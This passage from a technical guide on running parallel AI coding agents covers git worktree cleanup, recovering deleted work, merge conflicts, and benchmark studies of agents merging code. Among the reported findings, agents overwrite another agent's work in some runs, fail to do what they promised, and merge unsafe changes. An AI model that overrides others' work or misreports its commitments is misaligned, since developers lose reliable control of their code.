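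The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes. The study therefore shows only that any harm from less human review was too small or too slow to appear in reverts and quick fixes.

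Adding an AI reviewer doesn't seem to solve the volume problem either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI to review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. Most of those who used it still thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. In the web shop, a spelling correction on the help page could go through on automatic checks alone. Changes to prices, logins or migrations should always wait for human review.

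### Discarding a task step by step

Suppose the developer rejects the rounding fix. The agent's session should end first, so that it doesn't write to files during the cleanup. Then:

```
cd ~/shop-rounding
git status --short --ignored
scripts/cleanup-worktree
cd ~/shop
git worktree remove ../shop-rounding
git branch -D fix-rounding
git push origin --delete fix-rounding     # only if someone pushed it
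```

1. `git status` gives a last look at files that would disappear.
2. The cleanup script described earlier stops the task's servers and drops its databases.
3. `git worktree remove` deletes the directory, along with the worktree's private records in the main `.git` directory, including its index and the log of its HEAD. The branch and its commits remain.
4. `git branch -D` deletes the branch's name and its log. The commits are still in the shared object store, but no branch leads to them.
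5. The last command deletes the copy on the server.

The review worktree, `shop-review`, needs the same cleanup, except that it has no branch.

`git worktree remove` fails if the worktree contains modified or untracked files, and `--force` overrides this. According to Git's manual, removing a locked worktree requires `--force` twice.

The check doesn't cover ignored files. In November 2026, a developer tested this on Git 2.50.1 by putting an ignored `.env` file in an otherwise clean worktree. `git status` showed nothing, `git worktree remove` reported success, and the file was gone. The same happens to a local SQLite database or a notes file that matches an ignore pattern. Git never had a copy of these files, so only a backup can restore them.

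The lowercase `git branch -d` is meant to be safer because it refuses to delete unmerged work, but its check doesn't reliably show whether main has that work. Git compares the branch with its upstream if it has one, and otherwise with the current HEAD. If the agent pushed `fix-rounding` and set the server's copy as its upstream, the two match, and `-d` deletes the local branch even though main never received the work. If the team squash-merges each pull request into a single new commit, `-d` may refuse to delete a branch that the team has accepted. `git branch --no-merged origin/main` lists the branches with commits that main doesn't contain.

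### How long deleted work can be recovered

When Git deletes a branch, it prints the hash of the branch's last commit. A tutorial by the software company CloudBees shows the message as `Deleted branch new (was c9bd965)`. With that hash, one command brings a branch back:

```
git branch fix-rounding c9bd965
```

If the hash is lost, `git fsck --lost-found` can search for commits that nothing refers to. How long they remain depends on Git's housekeeping command, `git gc`, which other Git commands start automatically from time to time. Its manual for version 2.55 gives these defaults:

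| Record | Kept for | What removes it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for a commit still on the branch | 90 days | deleting the branch or worktree that the log belongs to |
| Log entry for a commit no longer on the branch | 30 days | the same |
| Commit or file contents that nothing refers to | 2 weeks | `git gc --prune=now` |
| Record of a worktree whose directory is missing | 3 months | `git worktree prune` |

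Git's reflogs record where each branch and each HEAD has pointed. They help most while the worktree still exists. If an agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~3` and drops three good commits, `git reflog` in that worktree lists the earlier positions, and `git branch rescued HEAD@{1}` creates a branch at the position before the reset.

A reflog also protects the commits it lists, because Git keeps everything that a branch, tag, index or reflog refers to. A commit that an agent dropped with a reset is therefore safe for about 30 days. Deleting the branch and worktree removes both of their reflogs, so a discarded task's commits are safe for only two weeks.

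Those two weeks start when Git last wrote the commit to disk, not when the developer deletes the branch. If the developer deletes a month-old branch, the next automatic cleanup may remove its commits. In a quiet repository, the commits may last for months, because cleanup normally waits until about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 pack files have built up.

If there is any chance that someone will want the work again, a tag is more reliable than the grace period:

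```
git tag rejected/rounding fix-rounding
```

A tag keeps the rejected commits until someone deletes the tag, and it usually takes little extra space. If the agent opened a pull request on GitHub, GitHub also keeps the pull request's commits after the branch is deleted. For pull request 123, `git fetch origin pull/123/head` downloads them.

Discarding a worktree can permanently delete uncommitted edits. If the agent had run `git add` on a file, its contents are in the object store, and `git fsck --lost-found` may recover them, but not the file's name. Unstaged edits are lost when `git worktree remove --force` deletes the directory. Committing everything before discarding a task takes a few seconds and makes the tracked files recoverable.

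An agent that runs out of disk space may try `git gc --prune=now`. This immediately deletes all unreferenced commits, including those from other tasks. According to Git's manual, it also increases the risk of corruption if another process is writing to the repository. When several agents are running, they should not be allowed to use this command.

### Cleaning up many worktrees

Agents create worktrees faster than people remove them, so several tools clean up automatically. Anthropic documents the most detailed rules. When an interactive Claude Code session in a worktree ends, Claude Code looks for changed or untracked files and new commits. If it finds none and the session has no name, it deletes the worktree and its branch without asking. Otherwise it asks the developer. It doesn't check for ignored files, so an unnamed session whose only product is an ignored file may lose it.

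Claude Code also runs a periodic sweep for worktrees that it created for sub-agents and background sessions. The sweep removes those older than a set number of days, but it leaves a worktree in place if:

- it contains changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits;
- the developer made it with `git worktree add`;
- it belongs to a `--worktree` session that the developer never moved to the background.

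Scripts use `claude -p` because it needs no one at the keyboard, but these runs end without a prompt and don't remove their worktrees. A script that starts ten tasks a night with `claude -p --worktree` therefore leaves ten worktrees behind each night unless it also removes them.

Locks protect work in progress. The sweep spares worktrees that Claude Code has locked for a running agent, and releases the locks of sessions that crashed. It never releases a lock that the developer set, so a lock is a good way to protect a session that is only paused:

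```
git worktree lock --reason "resume on Monday" ../shop-search
```

Codex and Cursor limit the number of worktrees instead. On a busy day, new worktrees can trigger the deletion of an old one that still matters, so locking it, or at least pushing its branch, is worthwhile there too.

Before deleting a worktree by hand or with a script, these commands show what it would take with it:

```
git worktree list --verbose             # locks and their reasons
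lsof -d cwd | grep shop-rounding        # programs running there
cd ~/shop-rounding
git status --ignored                    # edits, other files, an unfinished merge
git log --oneline HEAD --not --remotes  # commits that exist only on this computer
git for-each-ref --contains HEAD        # branches and tags that hold the last commit
```

If the last command prints nothing, HEAD is detached and removing the worktree would leave its latest commit without a name. The second command can miss an agent, because some harnesses return to the main checkout between commands and a paused session may have no running program. Age is a poor guide to whether a worktree is safe to remove, since an old one may hold the only copy of some work.

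The developer who ran the `.env` test wrote a cleanup tool that deletes a worktree only if programs can rebuild every ignored file in it. On a computer with 13 worktrees, it found only 2 safe to remove. The tool repeats all its checks just before each deletion, in case an agent has started writing in the meantime.

If someone deletes the directory with `rm -rf` instead, Git still treats the branch as checked out and won't delete it until `git worktree prune` clears the worktree's record. That record includes the log of the worktree's HEAD, so the log is worth reading before pruning if the directory was deleted by accident.

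### What discarding a task reverses

The steps above undo some of an agent's actions completely and others not at all:

| Agent's action | Does discarding the task undo it? | Prompt for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, create or delete tracked files in its worktree | yes | no |
| Commit to its own branch | yes | no |
| Install packages in the worktree's own folder | yes, apart from anything that install scripts did elsewhere | no, in a sandbox |
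| Change the task's own database | yes, once the cleanup script drops it | no |
| Write to the main checkout or another worktree | no | block |
| Delete another task's branch or stash entry | no, though recovery may be possible for a time | block |
| Change shared Git settings or hooks | no | yes |
| Push its own branch | only after deleting the server's copy, and others may have fetched it | yes |
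| Push to the main branch | no | block on the server |
| Change a shared database or cloud resource | no | yes |
| Send an email or a payment | no | yes |
| Send a password or customer data to another computer | no | block |

An agent can take the actions in the first four rows without prompting the developer, because everything it changes there disappears with the task. This removes most interruptions, since editing files and running tests make up most of a coding task. The developer can then give more thought to the few prompts that remain.

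That only works if the agent's commands can't have the effects listed in the lower rows, and you often can't tell from a command's name whether it has them, as with the test that sends an email. The developer therefore has to turn on the sandbox, restrict the network and keep real credentials out of the worktree before letting an agent run tests freely.

Better separation also moves actions up the table. For example, a migration that needs approval on a shared database doesn't need it on the task's own copy. When a task has no separate copy of a resource, such as a payment service without a test mode, the approval prompt has to stay.

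Permanent approvals undermine this arrangement because in Claude Code they normally apply in every worktree and remain in force after the task ends. The developer should give them only for commands whose effects are limited to those in the first four rows, whichever worktree the command runs in.

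## Merging branches that edit the same lines

Separate worktrees postpone conflicts until someone merges the branches the developer has accepted. If two agents have rewritten the same lines of `pricing.py`, Git reports the conflict at that point. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that keeping files apart during the work doesn't show that two changes are compatible.

### How a three-way merge works

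Git compares three versions of each file: one from each branch, and one from their merge base. Suppose the merge base contains this:

```
def round_price(cents):
    return int(cents)

def total(items):
    return round_price(sum(items))
```

On `fix-rounding`, the agent changes the second line so that half cents round up:

```
    return int(cents + 0.5)
```

On `discount-codes`, the other agent changes the last two lines:

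```
def total(items, discount=0):
    return round_price(sum(items) * (1 - discount))
```

An unchanged line separates the two edits, so Git puts both in the merged file. In general, let O be the text of a region at the merge base, and let A and B be its text on the two branches. Then Git's result is:

- B, if A = O (only the second branch changed the region)
- A, if B = O (only the first branch changed it)
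- A, if A = B (both made the same change)
- a conflict in all other cases

Now suppose the rounding agent also changes the last line, to round each item before adding them up. O, A and B all differ, and according to Git's manual, Git then leaves the choice to the user. If `fix-rounding` is already on the main branch and the developer merges main into `discount-codes`, the file looks like this:

```
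<<<<<<< HEAD
def total(items, discount=0):
    return round_price(sum(items) * (1 - discount))
||||||| 9c3b7d1
def total(items):
    return round_price(sum(items))
=======
def total(items):
    return sum(round_price(item) for item in items)
>>>>>>> origin/main
```

The first part comes from the current branch, the second from the merge base, and the third from main. Git includes the second part only if `merge.conflictStyle` is `diff3` or `zdiff3`. Either setting is worth using because a reader can't tell what each side changed without the merge base. According to Git's manual, the index also keeps up to three versions of a conflicted file, and `git show :1:pricing.py` prints the merge base version.

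Taking either side whole would lose something here. The first version drops the new rounding rule and the second drops the discount. A line that does both exists on neither branch:

```
    return sum(round_price(item * (1 - discount)) for item in items)
```

With a 10% discount, two items at 12.5 cents each cost 22 cents if the shop rounds each item and 23 cents if it rounds the total. Both versions of the code run without errors, so whoever resolves the conflict has to know which rounding rule the shop wants.

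### When the branches disagree about a file

The same rule covers whole files if "absent" counts as a version. Two kinds of conflict follow from it.

In a modify/delete conflict, one branch deletes a file that the other edits. Suppose one agent combines the shop's help pages into one and deletes `help/returns.html`, while another corrects the return period on that page. Git leaves the edited page in the directory with no conflict markers. An agent that only searches for markers will miss the conflict, and if it then runs `git add -A`, the old page stays in the project. `git status` lists such files as "deleted by us" or "deleted by them". The right fix here is to copy the corrected period into the combined page and delete the old one.

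In an add/add conflict, both branches create a file with the same name but different contents. Two agents that each need to display prices might both write a `format.py`. The merge base has no version of the file, so Git can only mark where the two differ. Often the best resolution is to keep one file and change the other branch's code to use it.

### How often agents' branches conflict

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 repositories, tried merging the two branches, and got a usable test result for 716 pairs.

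| Who wrote the two pull requests | Pairs with a conflict | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent product | 119 of 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agent products | 48 of 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Source code made up 84.4% of the 1,646 conflicted files. Lockfiles and dependency lists made up only 3.9%, but 19.2% of the conflicting pairs included at least one. About 42% of the conflicts involved adding or deleting a file (26.8% were modify/delete and 15.1% were add/add). Agents working without information about each other often make conflicting choices about which files the project should have.

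The gap between the two rows may not mean that different products work badly together. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories in a follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. They found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.078), and no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

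The follow-up also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests changed none of the same files. This can happen when the branches start from different commits. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits `pricing.py`. A colleague changes the same lines on main on Tuesday, and agent B starts from main on Wednesday to write a help page. B never touches `pricing.py`, but B's branch contains the colleague's version, so merging A's branch with B's produces a conflict. Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting commit, and all 48 merged cleanly. They couldn't rebuild the other 31.

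So comparing lists of changed files would have missed nearly half of these conflicts, and the 19.8% figure is probably too high for a developer who starts several branches from the same up-to-date commit.

*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests by coding agents conflicted with the branch they were meant to merge into. The typical conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

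The dataset leaves out merged pull requests, so this isn't the rate for all agent work. Developers resolve any conflicts before merging, and Git doesn't keep the conflicted state afterwards. This filter reduced Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset from 932,791 pull requests to 142,652. The remaining pull requests include some that developers abandoned, probably in some cases because of a conflict.

The conflict rate rose with pull request size, from 9.9% at about 2 changed lines to nearly 30% at 25, then leveled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines and fell slightly for the largest pull requests. By this measure, cutting a change from 180 lines to 90 does little to reduce conflicts. The follow-up by Subramanian and colleagues found that among merged pull requests that shared a source file, the rate rose over a wider range of sizes, from 10.3% for pairs with up to 1,000 changed lines to 34.3%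 for pairs with more than 20,000. Pairs that shared only one source file conflicted 5% of the time, so an overlap in one file is not a reason to stop an agent.

### From two branches to five

With n branches there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n(n − 1)/2)

The table uses the 19.8% rate, and also 10%, which is roughly what would remain if half of those conflicts came from outdated branches.

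| Branches | Pairs | P if p = 19.8% | P if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 48% | 27% |
| 4 | 6 | 73% | 47% |
| 5 | 10 | 89% | 65% |

These figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows, because real conflicts aren't independent. If one agent reformats the whole project, its branch may conflict with all the others. The share of pairs that conflict also varies by project, from almost none in a well-divided project to possibly most in one where every task changes the same central file. Xu and colleagues took one pair per repository, so their rate is an average over both kinds of project.

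This clustering usually makes the true chance of at least one conflict lower than the formula's result. In the extreme case, 19.8% of projects would have conflicts between all branches and the rest would have none, so the chance would be 19.8% for five branches as well as for two. At a 19.8% rate, five branches average about two conflicting pairs whether or not conflicts cluster, but with clustering some sets of five have many and others none.

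### Trial merges

Nobody needs to guess which branches conflict, because Git can try each merge without changing any working files:

```
git merge-tree --name-only fix-rounding discount-codes
```

According to Git's manual, `git merge-tree` uses the same features as a real merge but makes no commits and leaves the index and working files alone. The developer can therefore run it from any worktree while agents are working. For the two pricing branches, it prints the ID of the merged result, the conflicted file and an explanation:

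```
7d0c41e6b2f95a83c1de4470ab96f3528e1b7c09
pricing.py

Auto-merging pricing.py
CONFLICT (content): Merge conflict in pricing.py
```

The exit code is 0 for a clean merge and 1 for a conflict. Any other number means that the command itself failed. This Bash loop checks every pair, including each branch against main:

```
git fetch origin
branches="origin/main fix-rounding discount-codes product-search help-page"
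for a in $branches; do
  for b in $branches; do
    [[ $a < $b ]] || continue
    git merge-tree "$a" "$b" > /dev/null
    echo "$?  $a + $b"
  done
done
```

Subramanian and colleagues timed 5,940 trial merges. The median was 0.02 seconds, and 95% took half a second or less. They also trained models to predict conflicts from branch history. Checking the third of branch pairs that the best model ranked riskiest found 83% of the conflicts, but they recommend checking every pair when trial merges are this fast.

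Trial merges include only committed work, so agents have to commit regularly for them to be useful. Finding a conflict early gives the developer more choices. If `discount-codes` starts to conflict with `fix-rounding` after ten minutes, the developer can pause the discount agent until the rounding fix is on main. After two hours, much more code may depend on the conflicting lines.

### Which branch to merge first

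The following order works for most sets of finished branches:

1. Merge any branch that other tasks depend on.
2. Then merge the smallest branch that has no conflict with main.
3. Fetch, and run a trial merge of every remaining branch with the new main.
4. Update the remaining branches from main, each in its own worktree. Resolve any conflicts there and run the tests again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

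Small changes go first because they are quick to review and less likely to conflict, and each merge leaves fewer pairs of branches that could conflict. A large reorganization is sometimes an exception. If it splits `pricing.py` into three new files and a waiting branch changes two lines of the old one, it may be easier to merge the reorganization first and have an agent redo the two-line change.

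With five finished branches, updating all the remaining ones after every merge takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 updates and test runs, while updating only the next branch to merge takes four. This can save time when the tests are slow, as long as the trial merges are clean. An agent that is still working should get the new main sooner, once its own work is committed, so that it doesn't build more on old code.

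Agents aren't yet reliable at managing a whole queue of branches. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models queues of 32 or 33 pull requests and asked them to merge as many as they safely could, in a working order. Some pull requests conflicted, while others were duplicates or worked only together. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 66.6% on groups of related pull requests. A simple program that tried pull requests in order of arrival, and retried the failures as main changed, scored 53.1%. Only 8 of 324 runs handled a whole queue exactly right, and about 70% merged something unsafe.

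When Xiong and colleagues told the models how the pull requests were related, their scores rose to between 77.5% and 99.1%. An agent can therefore suggest a merge order, especially if the developer tells it which tasks depend on each other, but the developer should still approve each merge. A merge queue can automate the testing.

### Merge or rebase

A developer or agent can update a branch from main in two ways. `git merge origin/main` joins the two histories with one new commit. `git rebase origin/main` copies the branch's commits one by one onto the new main.

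| | Merge | Rebase |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to resolve | once for the whole branch | possibly again at each copied commit |
| The branch's earlier commits | unchanged | replaced by copies with new hashes |
| Updating a branch on the server | ordinary push | forced push |
| `--ours` during a conflict | the agent's branch | main, plus the commits copied so far |

Merging is usually better than rebasing for an agent's branch. A merge keeps the commit tagged as last reviewed in the branch's history and puts the whole resolution in one commit that the developer can inspect. If five commits changed the conflicting line, the agent may have to resolve five conflicts during a rebase. The intermediate commits that a rebase creates are also new combinations of code that nobody has tested.

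The last row of the table can easily mislead an agent. `git checkout --ours pricing.py` keeps the agent's version of the file during a merge, but during a rebase it keeps main's version and discards the agent's change.

Rebasing works well for a branch with one or two commits that nobody else has fetched. If the branch is already on the server, `git push --force-with-lease` is meant to stop the push from overwriting someone else's newer commits. But this option compares the server with the local record of the remote branch, which all worktrees share. If another agent has just run `git fetch`, the record is up to date and the push can overwrite commits that nobody working on the branch has looked at. Adding `--force-if-includes` prevents most of these overwrites.

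When `rerere.enabled` is set, Git records how someone resolved a conflict and reuses the resolution if the same conflict comes up again. This removes much of the repetition from a rebase. Worktrees share these records, so one agent's wrong resolution can reappear in another agent's branch.

### How well language models resolve conflicts

Tests from 2026 suggest that a model given only the conflicted code resolves somewhat more than half of conflicts correctly. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) compared models' resolutions with those the developers committed, using 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 repositories in 11 programming languages.

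| | Same code as the developer | Different code | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% |

Schesch and Ernst argue that a wrong resolution is worse for the developer than leaving the conflict in place. If every different resolution counts as wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro is worth using only when the harm from a wrong resolution is less than 1.25 times the benefit of a right one (52.6 divided by 42.1). For Grok 4 the limit is about 1.5, although it resolved far fewer conflicts. An agent's instructions should therefore allow it to stop and ask. But some of the different resolutions were probably fine, because the comparison ignored only differences in formatting and comments.

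Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used newer models and a more lenient comparison. On Java conflicts that needed judgment, GPT-5.4 matched the developer's resolution in 27 of 49 cases (55%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29 of 47 (62%). The true rates are probably higher, because the model that judged the matches had rejected about a third of the resolutions that people found acceptable. The best traditional merge tool matched 37%, mainly because it often produced no resolution. When such tools produced one, the better ones were nearly as accurate as the models.

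Simple rules also do fairly well. Subramanian and colleagues examined 1,469 conflicting passages from pairs of merged pull requests. Always taking the later pull request's version matched the maintainers' resolution 49.6% of the time. For 76.2% of the passages, the maintainers had taken one side or kept both. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) also cites earlier research showing that most conflicts need no new code. The datasets differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but these results make a score of 55% less impressive.

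None of these models could search the repository or run its tests. Current coding agents probably do better, because they can do both in a worktree and use newer models.

### When two tasks compete for the same code

Some conflicts go deeper than a few lines. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote pairs of tasks that change the same code in incompatible ways. For each pair they checked that some solution satisfies both tasks, and that merging two separate correct solutions doesn't produce it. With Claude Opus 4.8, both tasks passed their tests this often:

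| How the agents worked | Both tasks pass |
|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% |
| Two agents in parallel, both sets of edits applied | 10% |
| Two agents in parallel, Git merge | 14% |
| Two agents in parallel, Git merge and a conflict resolver | 16% |

Working one after the other cost almost the same as working in parallel. The six setups with other models showed the same pattern.

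The last row is weak evidence of how well a strong agent could resolve such a conflict, because the resolver is a very small model that *CooperBench* (2026) trained to clean up simple conflicts. The model sees only the conflicted lines and a little of the code around them.

Still, given the 54%, redoing the second task may be a practical alternative to resolving this kind of conflict. The developer merges the first branch, then has an agent start the second task over on a new branch from the updated main. This takes another run, but the new agent can see the first task's finished code. The old branch can serve as a reference.

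Letting parallel agents exchange messages helped much less. The best version raised the success rate from 16% to 32% and roughly doubled the cost. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

### Who should resolve the conflict

The agent that wrote the later branch is usually the best first choice to resolve a conflict. Its context includes the purpose of its change, and its worktree is already set up for running the tests. CAID, described earlier, also works this way.

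The main risk when an agent merges its own branch is that it favors its own task. When agents worked one after the other on competing tasks, Mediratta and colleagues found that the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of cases. The first task passed in 37% of runs with overwriting, compared with 73% of other runs. Showing the second agent the edit history doubled the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% across all tasks. The agents often seemed to treat the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

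The agent therefore needs to know why the other change exists, which the commits alone may not show. For the pricing conflict, the instruction could be:

```
Merge origin/main into this branch. The shop asked for the rounding
change on main: round each item before adding. Keep that behavior and
the discount codes. If both can't hold, run "git merge --abort" and
explain why.
```

A separate agent makes sense if the author's session has ended or one branch conflicts with several others. It has no stake in either change, but it needs both task descriptions and has to read more code. Soldani lists having a separate session or a person merge finished work as one of four ways to keep sessions from colliding. The experiments above don't compare a separate agent with the author, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

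A person should decide how to resolve the conflict if the two tasks require different behavior, such as different rounding rules, or if one branch deletes something that the other improves. The agent can still prepare the options and write the code after the decision.

The agent doesn't have to resolve lockfile conflicts by hand, because the package manager can regenerate the file. After resolving conflicts in `pyproject.toml`, the agent can take main's `uv.lock` and run `uv lock`. Running `pnpm install` resolves conflicts in pnpm's lockfile.

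### Checking the resolution

After the agent commits the merge, these commands show whether it kept both changes:

```
cd ~/shop-discounts
git grep -nE '^(<{7}|>{7}) '         # leftover conflict markers
git show --remerge-diff HEAD         # what the agent changed by hand
git diff --merge-base origin/main    # what the branch would change on main
uv run --locked --env-file .env pytest
```

The second command repeats the automatic merge and shows how the committed result differs from it, so the developer can review the agent's decisions without reading the rest of the merge. The third should show only the discount feature. If it also shows the rounding of each item being removed, the agent has undone the rounding fix.

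The tests matter more than another model's review of the code. In Shen's experiment, five resolutions were invalid because the file either was no longer valid Java or declared something twice. The model used as a judge accepted four of them, while an ordinary parser and a check for duplicate declarations caught all five.

Main now contains the rounding agent's tests, so running the whole suite covers both tasks. Soldani advises testing both the individual branches before the merge and the combined code after it. If the combined tests fail and the cause isn't clear, `git reset --hard HEAD^` returns the branch to its state before the merge so the agent can try again.

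## Finding failures that appear only after a clean merge

A merge without conflicts shows only that Git could combine the text of two branches. The combined program can still fail, even if each branch works alone:

- In a build conflict, the merged code doesn't compile, or it fails a check that reads the code without running it, such as a type check.
- In a semantic conflict, the merged code builds but does the wrong thing when it runs.

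Xu and colleagues describe these as layers below textual conflicts, since neither kind can appear until the text has merged. Their conflict rates, given earlier, cover only textual conflicts.

The same mistake can be either kind, depending on the language. Suppose the rounding agent renames `round_price` to `round_cents`, while the search agent writes new code that calls `round_price`. The merged program wouldn't compile in Rust, but in Python the shop would start normally and fail with a `NameError` when a customer first searches. Running a type checker such as mypy on the merged code finds this mistake in seconds.

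### A cache that hides a price change

A type checker can't find the next failure, adapted from an example by Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. The shop reads its prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache so that repeated reads are faster:

```
cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

def set_price(item, cents):
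    db[item] = cents
    cache.pop(item, None)      # forget the old price
```

Agent B, on another branch, adds a function that changes many prices at once:

```
def start_sale(new_prices):
    db.update(new_prices)
```

Git merges the two branches without a conflict. Then:

1. A customer looks at a mug that costs 100. The cache now holds 100.
2. The shop calls `start_sale({"mug": 80})`. The database now holds 80.
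3. Another customer looks at the mug, and `get_price` returns 100 from the cache instead of 80.

A's cache works only if every price change also clears the old price from it. A updated `set_price` to do this, because it was the only function that changed prices at the time. B couldn't see the cache, so it had no reason to clear it.

Both agents' tests may pass on the merged code despite the fault. If B's test starts a sale and then reads a price for the first time, the cache is empty and the test passes. To expose the fault, a test has to read a price, start the sale and read the price again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, so the developer has to ask for it after noticing that both branches deal with prices.

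### Two migrations that each work alone

The two migrations described earlier, one replacing the column `price` with `price_cents` and the other adding an index on `price`, also merge cleanly because they are in separate files. If each agent has its own database, both sets of tests pass.

If the rounding migration runs first, the search migration stops with an error because `price` no longer exists. If the search migration runs first, both succeed, but PostgreSQL deletes the index along with the column. The search page then fails when it queries `price`. The second order is worse for the shop because the migration tool reports success and customers find the error.

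### Measuring failures caused by the combination

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to count such failures. They run one set of tests three times: with only A's change, with only B's, and with both. Let F(A), F(B) and F(AB) be the sets of tests that fail in each case. The number of failures caused by the combination is

|F(AB) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

or the number of tests that pass with each change alone and fail with both.

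Running the same tests before and after a merge matters. Xia and colleagues at first ran only A's tests on A's change and only B's tests on B's change, but ran both sets on the merged code. If B's change broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Agents had also edited some test files. After the researchers corrected both problems, nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared.

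They then tested two very different groups of changes:

- **Real pull requests.** They took 417 pairs of pull requests that developers had already merged into Django, a Python web framework, and had agents redo each task separately. Only 1 of 834 runs showed a failure caused by the combination, and it involved a single test.
- **Constructed tasks.** They took 12 of Django's helper functions and wrote changes that renamed a helper, added a required argument or changed what it returned. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote new code that had to call the helper, without seeing the change. The combination failed in 105 of 108 runs.

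In one constructed task, the scripted change renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent wrote a function that removes spaces and hyphens before calling `phone2numeric`. The function passed its tests before the merge and failed them afterward because the old name was gone.

In another 108 runs, the agent first received an accurate message describing the finished change to the helper. Of these, 89 succeeded, including all 36 in which the return value had changed. When the change added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict.

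### Why neither rate applies to everyday work

The rate for real pull requests is probably too low. Developers had reviewed and merged both changes in every pair, so they may have already removed any incompatibility. The researchers also kept only pairs that merged cleanly and whose tests worked from a common starting commit.

The formula also seems to miss failures that only a test of a new feature would expose. Such a test fails on any branch that lacks the feature, so it can't pass with each change alone. Read literally, the formula would ignore a test that calls `start_sale` and exposes the stale price, because `start_sale` doesn't exist on A's branch. The formula mainly finds damage to behavior that existed before either change.

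The rate of 105 in 108 is far higher than ordinary work would produce, because the researchers broke a helper on purpose and required the agent to call it. The result shows that an agent can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about, but not how often two tasks collide this way. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the everyday rate would require records of parallel work as it was before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

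Mediratta and colleagues give another estimate for tasks known to depend on each other. In 70 of their pairs, the two agents' code had to work together. In a simplified example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks succeeded in 86% of cases, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded in 57%. Most of the web shop's tasks depend on each other less than this, so their combined code should fail less often.

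### What happened when agents could send messages

An accurate message may prevent most of these failures, but an early experiment with messaging between agents had discouraging results. In January 2026, *CooperBench* tested 2025 models on 652 pairs of features in 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each worked on one feature in their own container and could message each other at any time. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents completed both features in about 25% of cases, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both.

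Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. The messages reduced textual conflicts, especially when an agent sent a plan at the start (29.4% of those runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% of the others). But they didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents often told each other which lines they would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on separate line ranges but never discussed which parameter values to use, and the combined features failed.

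The researchers read 50 failed runs and found that 42% failed mainly because one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as though that work didn't exist. Another 32% failed because an agent didn't do what it had promised.

These success rates are now out of date, and the benchmark itself had problems. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the 652 pairs to be flawed or ambiguous. In one, the task description called a parameter `compress` while the hidden tests called it `compression`. Du and colleagues then recalculated GPT-5.5's published results:

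| How GPT-5.5 worked | All 652 pairs | 469 valid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents sharing Git | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead agent and a second agent | 61.8% | 74.4% |

The gap between one agent and two equal agents is much smaller here than it was with the 2025 models, but it hasn't disappeared for every model. On 47 valid pairs, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and two equal agents solved 13.

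The lead probably did better because it combined both features and tested the result before submitting. In the GPT-5.5 results published in May (CooperBench, 2026), the lead typically worked for about two minutes after the second agent had finished. This made the team slightly slower than one agent doing everything, which took 3 minutes 50 seconds compared with the team's 4 minutes 6 seconds.

### Which messages help

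The results of STALE and *CooperBench* are compatible because the messages were so different. In STALE, a program wrote a complete and correct message from a finished change. The message arrived before the agent wrote any code and covered exactly the function the agent had to call, so STALE shows how much the right information can help. In *CooperBench*, the agents had to decide what to share while their plans were still changing, and their partners had to read the messages and act on them. The agents often failed to provide the right information or to use it.

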